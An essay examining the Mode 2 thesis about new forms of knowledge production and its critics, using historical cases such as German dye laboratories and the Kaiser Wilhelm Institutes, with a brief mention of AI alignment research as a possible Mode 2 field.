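# The Mode 2 thesis about science and its critics, with AI alignment research as a test case

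## What does the Mode 2 thesis claim?

The Mode 2 thesis is a claim in the sociology of science that a new way of producing knowledge was emerging alongside the familiar science of university disciplines, journals and peer review. *The New Production of Knowledge* (Gibbons, Limoges and colleagues, 1994) calls the familiar kind Mode 1 and the new kind Mode 2. It describes Mode 2 as research that starts from a practical use, draws on several disciplines at once, takes place in companies and consultancies as well as universities, and is accountable to people beyond fellow scientists. The book sold well, and civil servants, management researchers and staff at newer universities took up its vocabulary, but many philosophers, historians and sociologists of science found the argument simplistic, banal, or both.

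### The book and the science policy of its time

Michael Gibbons, the first-named author, was director of the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex when the book came out, according to the career note in Gibbons (2000), *Mode 2 society and the emergence of context-sensitive science*. His co-authors were Camille Limoges, Helga Nowotny, Simon Schwartzman, Peter Scott and Martin Trow. By 2003 Nowotny had held a chair in social studies of science in Zurich, and Scott, a former editor of *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, was running Kingston University. *Some Current Changes in the Conditions of Research* (Elzinga, 2003) names the Swedish Council for Planning and Coordination of Research, a public body, as the project's sponsor. The council also holds the book's copyright.

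The Mode 2 thesis was directed against a picture of research that governments had built into their statistics. In the early 1960s the OECD, the organisation of rich industrial economies, sorted research spending into basic research, applied research and product development. In this scheme, curiosity drove basic research and nobody was to steer it, while markets and ministries could steer the rest. Science policy scholars call this the linear model of innovation, in which discoveries mature free from outside direction, are then applied, and finally reach customers as products. Elzinga traces how OECD doctrine moved away from this model, towards steering by social and market demand in the 1970s, orchestrating promising technologies in the 1980s, and "a new social contract for science" in the 1990s. He writes that by the end of the Cold War the old boundaries were no longer self-evident.

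*'Mode 2' Revisited* (Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons 2003), written by three of the six original authors, names three trends from which their analysis had started. The first was the steering of research priorities. The European Community ran its Framework programmes to meet social and economic needs, ministries set up their own research programmes, and research councils, which had mostly funded the best proposals they received, began to choose themes first. The second was commercialisation. As public money fell short, researchers looked for other funders, and universities discovered that they could own and sell their staff's findings. In Sweden, on Elzinga's figures, the faculty share of university funding fell from 60 per cent at the start of the 1990s to 40 per cent about a decade later. The third was accountability, through audits, impact studies and graded assessments of whole departments.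 Some of the paper's illustrations are later than the 1994 book (the main one is the 2001 round of the British Research Assessment Exercise), so they show that the policy climate continued after 1994, but they cannot all have been evidence for the original argument.

### Mode 1 and the five attributes

Gibbons and colleagues define Mode 1 as the ideas, methods, values and norms that grew up to spread the Newtonian model of science to more and more fields and to keep those fields in line with sound practice, so the term means more than just universities. In Mode 1, a discipline determines which problems matter, who may work on them and what counts as good work. Gibbons and colleagues note that many people equate Mode 1 with science itself, so they prefer the terms "knowledge" and "practitioners" when describing Mode 2. They add that this does not mean Mode 2 practitioners break the norms of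 scientific method.

Five attributes distinguish Mode 2, and the context of application is the one from which the others follow. In Mode 1, a scientific community sets and solves problems according to its own, largely academic, interests. Mode 2 knowledge is intended to be useful to somebody from the beginning, and the research goes ahead only once the negotiation includes the interests of the various parties. The worked example is the hypersonic aircraft. Beyond about Mach 6, an air-breathing engine has to keep its fuel burning in a supersonic flow, and when the thesis was published no theory could predict how such an engine would behave. Ground installations could not reproduce the combination of speed, pressure and temperature, wind tunnels ran for only a few seconds, and simulations lacked a predictive law of turbulence. Results from slower flight were no guide because some physical and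 chemical relations reverse between supersonic and hypersonic speeds. Engineers therefore had to start by inventing the instruments and methods needed to study the problem.

Mode 2 research is transdisciplinary, meaning that specialists develop a shared framework while working on a problem, whereas in multidisciplinary work each one only contributes a piece. The result cannot afterwards be separated into its physics and its chemistry. It contributes to theory as well as to practice, though it may not fit any existing discipline and need not found a new one. The people who took part are the first to learn the results, and they carry them to the next problem more in their heads than in journal articles. The opening chapter of *The New Production of Knowledge* gives the example of computational modelling, where people who build a model for one purpose end up with routines that are independent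 of it and can be used for quite different purposes.

In the Mode 2 thesis, heterogeneity means that competent research goes on in many kinds of places, that these places are linked, and that short-lived teams form around a problem, then dissolve and regroup elsewhere with other members. The places include think-tanks, government agencies, consultancies and small technology firms. Elzinga describes a type of biotechnology company that produces and sells knowledge about molecules and genes, but makes no drugs, in anticipation of products twenty or thirty years away. The OECD's old categories would have placed this sort of work in a university.

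The 1994 book pairs reflexivity with social accountability. Reflexivity means that researchers working on a question with no purely technical answer must take the standpoint of the people the answer will affect, which changes which research seems worth doing. The book mentions "clean" technologies, which involve commercial gain but also collapsing ecosystems and public health. A team that optimised one of these and ignored the others would have misunderstood its task. For that reason, lawyers, social scientists and business people join such teams, and concerned groups outside demand a say in the agenda.

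Finally, quality control is broader in Mode 2. In Mode 1, researchers judge work in their own discipline, and they qualify as peers through their earlier contributions. In Mode 2, reviewers still assess intellectual merit, but they also ask whether the solution will compete in the market, whether it is worth its cost, and whether the public will accept it. British research councils put this into practice when they seated representatives of "users" next to scientists. Gibbons and colleagues concede that this broader review makes good science harder to identify, but deny that it must make science worse.

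### Why not call it applied science?

Nowotny and colleagues reject the term "applied science" for work like the hypersonic example because it implies that the science is finished before anyone applies it. They define the context of application as the total environment in which problems arise, people develop methods and spread results, and uses take shape. In the hypersonic case the relevant science did not exist, and the work on instruments came before both basic and applied research in the usual sense. Results that look applied can also lead to new theory. Nowotny and colleagues add that planning an application requires knowing roughly what the science will deliver, which nobody knows in Mode 2.

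This is a good argument against the linear model, but it is less clear whether it separates Mode 2 from applied science as engineers have practised it. According to the 1994 book, chemical engineering, aeronautical engineering and computer science were never "applied" sciences strictly speaking, because they arose from the lack of a relevant science. These fields then became university disciplines and came to work in the style of Mode 1. They share part of the context of application with Mode 2, and differ only in degree: in Mode 2 the context is "more complex" and the demands on it are more diverse. The book offers no measure of how complex the context must be to count as Mode 2.

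### What the 2001 book added

Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons (2001) wrote *Re-Thinking Science* to supply the account of society that they thought the first book lacked. They describe a "Mode-2 society" in which the state, the market, culture and science are no longer clearly separate. This contradicts a standard idea in sociology, differentiation, which holds that science, politics and the economy are distinct spheres with their own standards. They date the loosening of those spheres to two shocks, the oil crisis of 1973–75 and the collapse of Communism in 1989, which ended a period when both politics and science had looked predictable. As they put it, society had begun to speak back to science after long being spoken to.

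The phrase "context of application" gave way to a scale of contextualisation, which describes how far society shapes the research itself. National research programmes are weakly contextualised. *Re-Thinking Science*, an article by Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons that shares the book's main title, argues that such a programme has to simplify its social setting and its science to succeed at all, and so loses some of the potential of each. Most Mode 2 work falls in the middle range, in "transaction spaces" where people from different worlds deal with one another and local circumstances shape the results. Contextualisation is strong where science and society act powerfully on each other, as when research meets a broad movement like feminism or environmentalism. The scale makes it awkward to look for evidence, because government steering was the first trend that Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons cited for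 the transformation of research, yet a national programme, the plainest case of steering, now counts as only weakly contextualised.

All this happens in the agora, the Greek word for a public square used for both politics and trade, though the term here covers more than either. Experts, organisations and "jostling" publics meet there, frame problems and produce knowledge, whereas an older account would have them only receive it. Gibbons had earlier called the same space the market-place and contrasted it with Plato's view that truth needed an Academy at some distance from the crowd. The knowledge produced in the agora should be "socially robust", meaning that it holds up outside the laboratory and with the people it concerns.

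The authors also corrected their first book. They decided that "context of application" still suggested that researchers could know in advance where their results would be of use, and so brought back the linear model. They proposed adding a "context of implication", in which researchers try to anticipate consequences that nobody can yet know. A team designing a crop for dry soil knows its context of application. What the crop might do to land prices, seed markets or wild plants in thirty years belongs to the context of implication. The advice to think about such effects is sensible enough, but as a description of how science now works, the idea is harder to check than the one it replaced, because it is difficult to observe whether researchers are trying to anticipate them.

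### Four claims under one name

*Re-thinking new knowledge production* (Hessels and van Lente, 2008) reviewed the scholarly reception of Mode 2, compared the thesis with seven rival diagnoses, and concluded that it was time to separate its "five major constitutive claims" and investigate each one. A coarser division is enough for the dispute between the thesis's proponents and its critics. The thesis makes a historical claim and claims about generality, coherence and policy.

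The thesis makes the historical claim that a shift towards Mode 2 occurred. Gibbons and colleagues call their explanation for this shift the core of the thesis. They argue that mass higher education trained more researchers than the disciplines could employ, and the surplus went into industry, government laboratories and consultancies. Meanwhile, firms and public bodies wanted more specialist knowledge, and cheap travel and telecommunications let researchers at these scattered sites work together. Their account of the size of the shift varies. In the introduction to their 1994 book, they describe Mode 2 as "supplementing" rather than supplanting Mode 1, but also as irreversible. Elsewhere in the book, they describe research as "advancing into a new phase".

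*The New Production of Knowledge* makes a bolder claim about generality, that Mode 2 is "spreading across the entire landscape of science and technology". Gibbons's lecture *What kind of university?* extends the claim to the social sciences and humanities. The book's introduction offers narrower support, arguing that the new attributes turn up most often at the research frontier and among leading figures, and that 5 per cent of scientists seem to make most of the advances. If so, the trend matters, but it could matter a great deal without changing how the other 95 per cent work.

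The Mode 2 thesis claims that the five attributes form a coherent "mode" rather than a list of trends, and that they amount to a transformation in combination, not singly. It does not require every instance of Mode 2 to have all five.

The thesis also extends to policy. The first page of the introduction states that "No judgement is made as to the value of these trends", but by its end the introduction calls for national institutions to be "de-centred" and more permeable. It also describes governments opening up bodies that they once founded to protect science, and warns that states will neglect the new task of managing collaboration and competition "to their cost".

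Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Suppose that biotechnology changed in the 1980s, but its firms and reviewers changed at different times for unrelated reasons, and universities did best by ignoring the changes. Then there was a shift, but nothing else in the thesis holds. Or suppose that researchers everywhere have always worked with an eye to use and answered to patrons. Then the attributes are general, but there was no transformation, and the attributes may still not cluster. A small and very old kind of research, such as the work of a military arsenal, could combine all five attributes while the rest of science showed none of them. And a government might have excellent reasons to open its universities to outsiders, such as a belief that taxpayers deserve a say, even if research had not changed in a century. Proponents of the thesis rely on the historical claim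 to argue for reform (Mode 2 is here, so "the problem is how to understand and manage it"), but reform can be justified without that claim, and the claim does not justify reform without some view of what science is for.

Different evidence bears on each claim.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The same measure rises over time, for example the share of papers with an author outside a university, or of funds with a stated use attached | The measure stays flat, or was just as high in an earlier period |
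| Generality | The rise appears field by field, including fields far from markets and ministries, such as pure mathematics | The rise is confined to fields like biotechnology and computing |
| Coherence | In a sample of projects, those that have one attribute tend to have the other four | The attributes come and go independently |
| Policy | Institutions that opened up do better than similar ones that did not, by a standard that someone is willing to defend | They do no better, or do so only by a standard that few people share |

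The starting date matters a good deal for the historical row. Gibbons and colleagues say that universities acquired "a distinct research function" after the Second World War, so a series that begins in 1950 would compare Mode 2 with what may have been an unusual few decades. In 2003, Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons described both books as reflective essays, not empirical studies, so most of this testing fell to others.

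Three critics shaped the debate most. Peter Weingart, a German sociologist of science, argued that much of Mode 2 was old and that the rest was true mainly of fields close to policy. Benoît Godin, a Canadian historian of science policy and its statistics, read the thesis as "performative history", an account of change that helps bring that change about. Terry Shinn, a sociologist of science working in Paris, complained that he found political commitment in the thesis instead of theory and data.

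All of them were arguing about science in the twentieth century, but the label can also be applied to newer fields. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It includes work on training these systems, testing them and finding out what goes on inside them. *The New Production of Knowledge* (1994) had already listed artificial intelligence among the new fields whose researchers study "specific ordered structures" instead of the basic principles of the world, and alignment seems to fit the book's description of Mode 2 even more closely. Its problems come from systems that people are building and using. Its researchers work in companies, non-profit groups and government institutes as well as universities, and they come from computer science, mathematics and philosophy, with no single discipline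 in charge of the field.

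## Was Mode 2 new?

A way of doing research can be new in at least three senses. It is new in kind if nobody did it before. It is larger in share if people already did it, but it now makes up more of all research. It is newly legitimate if people did it all along, perhaps often, but universities and funding councils have only recently begun to treat it as proper science. One chemist who tested dyes for a cloth manufacturer in 1880 is enough to show that commercial research was not new in kind a century later, but finding out how many such chemists there were, or whether professors respected them, requires other evidence.

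The proponents of Mode 2 used "new" in all three ways. In 2000 Gibbons described practices coherent and different enough "to be called a new form of knowledge production", which is a claim about kind. The 1994 book's explanation concerns numbers, since it starts from universities training more researchers than the disciplines could employ. Gibbons and colleagues also address legitimacy when they suggest that one could write the history of knowledge since the seventeenth century as a series of attempts by outsiders to have their work recognised as scientific. They admitted that existing practices might absorb the changes, making a new label unnecessary, and that the answer depended partly on more data.

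They were less open-minded about how critics would respond. They wrote that intellectual innovations tend to be scorned, then ignored, and finally claimed by former opponents as their own invention. On this view, a critic who objects that scientists have always worked this way has just reached the last stage. But a critic who was right would make the same objection, so only the historical record can settle whether the objection is correct.

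### Research for use before the research university

Benoît Godin raised the historical objection early, in *Writing Performative History* (1998). He disputed the thesis's claim that disciplinary science came first and that research driven by practical problems grew out of it. His subtitle, *The New New Atlantis?*, alludes to a Francis Bacon story that appeared in the 1620s, about an island with a royal research foundation. The foundation's fellows collect foreign books, study craftsmen's techniques, look for practical uses in one another's experiments, and meet to decide which inventions to publish. The story is fiction, and the fellows have little social accountability, since they swear an oath of secrecy and keep some discoveries even from the state. But the story shows that the idea of organised, collaborative research for practical ends was in print long before the modern research university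 existed.

In 2000 Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff went further, arguing that Mode 2 is "the original format of science" and that academic institutions came later. They are proponents of a rival model, the Triple Helix, in which university, industry and government stay distinct but increasingly overlap. They cite Godin, along with Weingart, who asked in his title whether Mode 2 was old wine in new bottles. Networks of scientists existed before research universities did. Marin Mersenne, a seventeenth-century French friar, connected European scientists through letters and visits, and academies did the same for particular cities and countries. They also report that a 1938 dissertation by the sociologist Robert Merton found that between 40 and 60 per cent of seventeenth-century discoveries originated in practical problems such as navigation and mining.

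Merton's figure does not support a claim as strong as theirs. If 40 to 60 per cent of discoveries had practical origins, then 40 to 60 per cent did not, so the science of the period was a mixture from the start. The figure also covers only where the problems came from, not who judged the results or whether people from different trades worked on the problems together.

The British competition to find a ship's longitude, which Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff also mention, matches more of the five attributes. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method accurate to within half a degree. It appointed commissioners, including admirals, politicians and professors of mathematics and astronomy, to judge the entries, and it required a trial on a voyage to the West Indies. John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, competed against astronomers who wanted to use the position of the moon. So the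 problem came from users, people in very different occupations worked on it, and a mixed panel judged whether the solution would work at sea. However, the clockmakers and the astronomers were rivals and developed no common framework, so the episode was not transdisciplinary in the thesis's sense.

*Mode 2 and its discontents*, a post on the Soft Machines blog, gives the example of thermodynamics, which developed in the nineteenth century in close exchange with the design of heat engines. This example is a particular problem for the argument that the hypersonic aircraft was not applied science because the relevant science did not yet exist. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot asked, in 1824, how much work a given amount of heat could yield. By the same reasoning, the steam engine was not applied science either, so the argument cannot show that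 a new period had begun.

### When did Mode 1 begin?

If Mode 2 came first, the origin of Mode 1 needs explaining. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff argue that scientists and their allies constructed it to justify autonomy when science was still a fragile institution. In the late nineteenth century, American industrialists gave fortunes to universities, and many academics feared that the donors would hire and fire professors and decide which topics were acceptable. Henry Rowland, a physicist and president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, responded with the doctrine that any outside interference would harm research. Merton strengthened it in 1942, when he set out the norms of science, such as universalism and scepticism, to defend science against Nazi race doctrine and Lysenko's attack on genetics in the Soviet Union.

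The third contribution was the report on post-war research that Vannevar Bush wrote for the American president in 1945. According to Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff, Bush's first draft would have divided government money among universities by student numbers, which would have helped the large state universities of the Midwest. The final version replaced this formula with peer review, which private foundations had used in the 1920s and 1930s. Because leading scientists would sit on the committees, the money was likely to go to an elite. If this is right, peer review, one of the most familiar features of Mode 1, had been used to distribute public money in the United States for only about fifty years when Gibbons and colleagues described it as traditional.

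This is a plausible account of why people defended pure science, but it does not show that pure science was merely a defence. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff call Mode 1 a "construct" built on the material base of Mode 2. Yet once a public body funds a project because other specialists rate it highly, specialists are deciding which problems matter, which is what Mode 1 means. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff also describe universities devoted to pure research existing for many years in parallel with the land-grant universities, which Congress had endowed for practical subjects. Near the end of the same article they call Mode 2 "an historically emerging structure", which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it was the original format of science. Perhaps they mean that the practices are old and the present network of universities, firms and governments is new, but they do not say so.

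In *Mode 2*, a handbook entry, Langemeyer and Zimpelmann suggest that the trouble arises because the two modes are ideal types, simplified pictures that no real case has to match in full, and because the proponents did not develop their diagnosis empirically or historically. Whether Mode 2 emerged therefore depends on whether Mode 1 ever existed, since comparing an idealised past with an untidy present will always turn up a transformation. Langemeyer and Zimpelmann also note that Nowotny described Mode 1 in 1999 as a "necessary myth", so at least one of the six original authors had moved some way towards the critics.

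Olle Edqvist reached a similar conclusion from Swedish research policy. As Nowotny and colleagues summarise his article, he held that distributed knowledge production was the historical norm and academic science the newcomer. He found that Swedish policy had a layer from the 1940s that treated science as the motor of progress, one from the 1960s that treated it as a way to solve problems, and one from the 1990s that treated it as a strategic opportunity. These layers are too recent to establish what the norm was before 1940, but they do show that a government was asking scientists to solve society's problems a generation before the 1994 book.

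According to later accounts of *The Governance of Science* (2000), by the sociologist and philosopher of science Steve Fuller, he complained that supporters of the thesis trace Mode 1 back to the Scientific Revolution but Mode 2 only to the end of the Second World War or the Cold War. He placed the institutional beginnings of both in the nineteenth century, Mode 1 in its third quarter and Mode 2 in its fourth. Gibbons and colleagues are vulnerable to this complaint because they use two dates for Mode 1, the age of Newton in their definition and the years after 1945 in their account of university research. If Fuller is right, Mode 1 had no long period of dominance before Mode 2 began.

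### The dye industry's laboratories

In 1856 William Perkin, a chemistry student in London, tried to make quinine from a coal-tar product and got a purple dye instead. German firms soon dominated the dye industry that followed. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff remark that Karl Marx built a thesis about science-based industry on this one example. Although one example is a poor basis for a general law, it is enough to test the claim that something had never happened before.

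Dye research took place in a context of application in nearly the full sense of the thesis. In 1868 Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann, working in Adolf Baeyer's laboratory in Berlin, made alizarin, the red dye of the madder plant. Their method needed bromine, which was too expensive for a factory, so they worked with Heinrich Caro, a chemist at the firm BASF, on a cheaper method that used sulphuric acid. Indigo took much longer. Baeyer had a synthesis by 1880 and worked out the structure of the molecule in 1883, but BASF did not bring synthetic indigo to market until 1897, using a different route that Karl Heumann had found in Zurich. Theory and product developed together, and the search moved back and forth between university and firm. By this time the large firms also had their own research laboratories. Bayer opened one at Elberfeld in 1891 and staffed it with university-trained chemists.

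Quality control was broad too. Dyers asked whether a colour would survive washing and sunlight, managers asked what it would cost to make, and after 1877 German patent examiners decided whether a process was original. These are much the same questions Mode 2 reviewers are supposed to ask.

The fit with the other attributes is worse. Organic chemists led the work and engineers scaled up their results, so each group contributed separately. The firms' chemists were permanent employees in a hierarchy, whereas Mode 2 teams are supposed to dissolve once they have solved their problem. There was also little social accountability. Synthetic alizarin ruined madder growers in the south of France, and synthetic indigo ruined the indigo districts of India. A Mode 2 team would have had to consider the growers' standpoint, but the growers had no say in the research.

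### The Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes

Fuller's own example was the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes, a group of German research institutes outside the universities. The society that ran them held its founding meeting in January 1911, and the first two opened in 1912. That was a little over eighty years before Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff began to publish on their Triple Helix model, not the century given in accounts of Fuller's argument. Industrialists and bankers gave most of the initial capital, the Prussian state provided land and some salaries, and the universities contributed professors more than money, although the same accounts describe joint funding from all three. The institutes also came too late for the last quarter of the nineteenth century, when Fuller says Mode 2 began. The Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, a state institute for physics and measurement, fits that date better, as it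 opened in 1887 on land from the industrialist Werner von Siemens. None of this weakens Fuller's main point, because an example from 1911 is early enough to support it.

The institutes differed widely. Mine owners and the city of Mülheim backed an institute for coal research in the Ruhr, where chemists found a way to make liquid fuel from coal in the 1920s. At the institute for chemistry in Berlin, the chemist Otto Hahn and the physicist Lise Meitner studied radioactivity with no product in view. Fritz Haber's institute for physical chemistry, which the banker Leopold Koppel paid for, turned to poison gas research during the First World War. Haber brought chemists, physicists, medical researchers and soldiers together around one problem, and in that respect his wartime institute resembles a Mode 2 team more closely than anything in the dye industry does. It also shows that researchers can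 work across disciplines, on a problem from outside science and for a demanding user, without answering to the people their work will affect.

The society's usual policy was to choose an outstanding scientist and let him build an institute around his own interests. This produced lasting institutions with powerful directors and left many decisions about what to study to a scientist, as in Mode 1.

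| Attribute | Dye laboratories, about 1870–1900 | Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes, from 1911 |
|---|---|---|
| Context of application | Yes: professors and firms worked on substances that dyers would buy | At some institutes, such as coal research, but not at others |
| Transdisciplinarity | Weak: chemists led and engineers scaled up the results | Occasional, and strongest in Haber's institute during the war |
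| Heterogeneity of sites | Many linked sites, but permanent staff | A new kind of site with mixed funding, but permanent institutes |
| Reflexivity and social accountability | Little sign of either | To donors and the state, hardly to the wider public |
| Quality control | Customers, managers and patent examiners as well as chemists | Mainly the scientific reputation of the director, with some influence for patrons |

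Gibbons and colleagues do not require every instance of Mode 2 to have all five attributes, so a defender of the thesis cannot exclude these two cases just because neither has all five. If a biotechnology firm of the 1990s can count as Mode 2 without consulting the public, so can BASF in the 1890s. The defender may set a stricter standard, but must then apply it to recent research as well, and it is not obvious that the hypersonic aircraft would meet it.

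These cases show that the context of application was not new in kind, and neither were linked research sites outside the university or judges who are not scientists. The whole combination may still have been new. Public accountability is the attribute most likely to be original. Gibbons and colleagues attribute its growth to recent public concern about the environment, health, privacy and procreation, which increased the number of groups that wanted to influence research. But it too has precedents. In Britain, campaigners against vivisection helped bring about an Act of 1876 that required scientists to hold a licence for experiments on live animals. That gave outsiders some control over methods, but no part in choosing research problems.

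### The reply that the dynamics changed

Nowotny and colleagues answered part of this criticism in 2003. They accept that the diversity of research sites is "not especially new", because research communities have always crossed national and cultural boundaries, but they argue that these communities now work differently. Researchers used to depend on meetings, letters and telephones, and now information technology has made contact between them "unconstrained – and instantaneous", which erodes the old hierarchies. Research communities also now include think-tanks, management consultants and activist groups. They also grant that ministries of health, defence and agriculture had run highly prescriptive programmes for some time, and that research funding "has always come from a plurality of sources".

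This reply has some merit, because a large enough difference in degree can become a difference in kind. A group that exchanges data every hour can divide up work in ways that Mersenne's correspondents could not. But Nowotny and colleagues do not say how much denser or faster contact has to become before it counts as a transformation, and they offer no measurement of it. "Unconstrained" is also too strong by their own account. A few pages earlier they explain that valuable intellectual property cannot be given away in open journals or at open conferences, which restricts the circulation of findings however fast communication becomes.

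The reply is also narrow. Better communications may explain why scattered groups work together more, but not why research councils put users on their panels or why patrons choose the problems. *Re-Thinking Science* was the obvious place for a fuller answer, but it instead gave an account of society and answered a different criticism, that Mode 2 was only a secondary activity dependent on Mode 1.

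These examples do not refute the claim that the share of such research has grown, because a handful of old cases cannot show how common it was, but the claim is largely unsupported. Nowotny and colleagues write that pure research "is now a minority preoccupation – even in universities", but they give no figure for the present or the past. Growth in the number of research sites does not show that the share rose, since academic research grew as well. Suppose that a country had 1,000 researchers in 1900, of whom 400 worked on practical problems outside the disciplines, and 100,000 in 1990, of whom 40,000 did so. People would have seen many new consultancies and company laboratories as the number of these researchers grew a hundredfold, but their share would have stayed at 40 per cent. Publication counts can partly test the claim for recent decades. For earlier periods, Merton's figures are at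 least a reason not to assume that the share started out low.

### Approval and political choice

The case that Mode 2 was new is strongest for the legitimacy of useful research, and much of the evidence comes from Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff. If Rowland, Merton and Bush established the idea that outside interests corrupt research, useful research may have been common in the decades after 1945 but less prestigious than pure research. Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff expect economic development to become the main justification for high research spending. They describe members of Congress bypassing peer review to send research money to universities in their own regions, much as they would fund a road or a bridge. Columbia University, part of the old elite, hired the same lobbying firm as less well-known universities, relabelled its chemistry department "The National Center for Excellence in Chemistry",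 and received a special federal appropriation to renovate it.

This is a change in what a leading university will openly do for money, but it is partly a return to earlier practice. The American land-grant universities had done practical research with public approval since the nineteenth century, and Edqvist's second Swedish layer dates from the 1960s. So the approval was new mainly for elite universities and for research councils of the post-war kind, and newer in some countries than in others. This is a much smaller change than a new mode of producing knowledge, though it matters a good deal to people who work in those institutions.

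Dominique Pestre, a French historian of science, offers a better way to describe such changes with his idea of regimes of knowledge, the combinations of institutions, laws, money and beliefs under which people produce knowledge in a given period. In *Saberes e ciências do Renascimento aos nossos dias* (2022), the general conclusion to a three-volume history that he directed, he declines to treat science as something that stays the same through the centuries. This counts against Etzkowitz and Leydesdorff as well as the Mode 2 thesis. If science has no fixed nature, it has no original format either, and Mersenne's letters and BASF's laboratories are two different arrangements that happen to share some features.

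Pestre also objected, as Nowotny and colleagues report it, that both of their books understated how far the changes in science resulted from political and social choices. They agreed that the neglect of power was among the most significant weaknesses of the two books. The concession matters because the 1994 book had called Mode 2 irreversible, and political choices can sometimes be reversed. For example, part of the commercialisation of American universities rests on the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let them keep the patents on inventions from federally funded research. Congress could amend that law, whereas nobody can easily undo the growth in the number of graduates.

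## Did science as a whole change, or only the fields close to policy?

Even if a legislature could reverse the change, it might have reached every field of research while it lasted. The thesis claims that Mode 2 is spreading everywhere, and this claim is so broad partly because of how Mode 1 is defined. According to *An Epoch-Making Change*, a critique of the thesis, Gibbons and colleagues identify Mode 1 with modern science going back to early modern times. Under that definition, whatever follows Mode 1 must be a change in science as a whole, even if the evidence comes from a handful of fields.

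The answer also depends on how one counts. In his 2009 farewell lecture at the University of Bielefeld, *Wissenschaftssoziologie als Gesellschaftsdiagnose*, Weingart remarked that the linear model was used to justify less than 10 per cent of American spending on research and development, although it dominated official policy. Measured by money, most research had some other justification even when Mode 1 was supposedly at its height. The claim that science as a whole changed is most interesting for the small share that the linear model did justify, where disciplines had the best chance of choosing their own problems.

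### Weingart's alternative explanation

Peter Weingart's 1997 article *From 'Finalization' to 'Mode 2'* makes the main objection to the claim that science as a whole changed. It compares Mode 2 with the finalization thesis of the 1970s, which also concerned how outside goals enter research. That thesis held that society could steer a field towards its own goals once the field's basic theory was complete. It specified which fields outsiders could steer and which they would probably damage, whereas the Mode 2 thesis sets no such limit.

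His argument has four steps, and his later writings supply most of the detail.

1. Some fields do have the attributes of Mode 2, such as problems from outside science and judges who are not scientists.
2. These are mainly fields close to policy, such as research on the environment and on technological risks.
3. They have these attributes because politics has come to depend on science ("scientification"), which in turn draws science into political conflict ("politicisation").
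4. This process changes how science and politics deal with each other, but it does not replace the scientific way of deciding what is true.

If all four steps are right, Gibbons and colleagues mistook a change on one of science's borders for a change in the whole territory.

For the first two steps, Weingart (*EMBO Reports*, 2002) pointed to the environmental sciences, which began in ecology and spread into fields as different as social risk assessment and environmental psychology. He called them the model for "post-normal science", meaning research that is close to politics, needs society's approval and depends on knowledge from outside. Rammert similarly writes in *Two styles of knowing* (2004) that new research networks around "great problems of mankind" developed beside the system of closed disciplines, which continued to exist.

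The third step has better support. Environmental pollution became a political issue only after scientists had found the pesticide DDT in the food chain. Influence also ran from politics to science. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, experts contradicted one another in public hearings, and many people concluded that each side had recruited its own experts. After Chernobyl, a politician ate salad on national television to show that the vegetables were safe. Weingart adds that individual experts lost authority in such disputes, while appeals to scientific evidence became more powerful than ever. *Public Epistemologies and Intellectual Interventions in Contemporary Italy* also describes democracies today as both more reliant on experts and more suspicious of them.

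Climate research in Germany shows both processes. In 1986 the German Physical Society warned of a climate catastrophe, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* printed a picture of Cologne cathedral sinking into the sea. A commission created the following year recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 25 to 30 per cent by 2005, parliament committed itself to 25 per cent, and climate researchers gained continuing funds. The physicists told the user about the problem, although the phrase "context of application" might suggest that the user brings the problem to the scientists. Weingart reports similar findings from studies of large German funding programmes, in which ministries depended on scientists to define the problems and could influence the content of research only by choosing which programmes to fund.

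Weingart also describes a life cycle in which a new field begins with warnings and promises, wins funds, and then becomes more specialised, more abstract and less relevant to its original problem. If this is common, Mode 2 may be an early stage of many fields. A survey at any time would then find some fields in that stage, even if science as a whole were not changing. He does not say how often the cycle occurs, and climate research is a doubtful example, since governments still rely on its projections. But chemical engineering and computer science roughly followed this pattern, settling into Mode 1 as they matured.

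Scientification and the Mode 2 explanation both start from the growth of science, so they conflict less than they first seem to. Weingart cites an estimate that since the seventeenth century the number of scientists has tripled each time the population doubled. In his account, competition then drives researchers into narrower specialities or on to new objects of study, so growth produces more divisions. In the 1994 book, growth weakens the divisions by sending surplus graduates into companies and consultancies. Both could happen at once, for instance if researchers became more specialised but worked in more mixed teams.

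The second step is the weakest. Biotechnology and computing fit the Mode 2 description at least as well as environmental research does, yet they are closer to markets than to ministries. Weingart's later work adds more pairs to cover them. Innovation comes to depend on science while science becomes commercial, and scientists also court the media to win support. But it is hard to name many fields that have no such relationship with politics, business or the media. By 2002 he was writing of a loss of distance between science and society in general, and he called that distance "the most important basis for the production of reliable knowledge". According to the publisher's summary of his *Die Stunde der Wahrheit* (2005), the shrinking distance even changes the concept of knowledge.

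So Weingart later gave up much of the claim that only a few fields had changed, but he kept the fourth step. In 2002 he wrote that public acceptance had joined truth as a test of scientific claims in public debate, but that it supplemented scientific verification rather than replacing it. The 1994 book says almost the same about quality control in Mode 2. The two sides disagree more clearly about whether the border between science and the rest of society still exists.

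### What the boundaries used to do

Shinn (2002), in *La Triple Hélice y la Nueva Producción del Conocimiento*, describes the Mode 2 thesis as radically opposed to differentiation. In his reading, its proponents deny the distinctions between science and technology, between industry and university, and between knowledge and society. He objects that they never explain how these distinctions worked in the past, what weakened them, or what their disappearance would mean for sociological theory.

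A professor in 1950 might have had several protections from a minister who disliked her results: a permanent post, a journal whose editors answered to other scientists, and a grant committee of colleagues. Each of these can weaken while the others hold. Anyone who claims that the boundary between science and politics has dissolved should be able to say which protections failed and when. The two shocks that Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons cite, the oil crisis and the collapse of Communism, may explain why governments wanted more from researchers, but they do not explain why a permanent post or an independent journal would have stopped protecting anyone.

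Shinn is less fair when he says the thesis condemns the university to wither, because the introduction to the 1994 book describes Mode 2 as supplementing Mode 1. Nowotny and colleagues complained in 2003 that their argument had been radically simplified and collapsed into a single phrase. Some of their critics contributed to this, as did their admirers.

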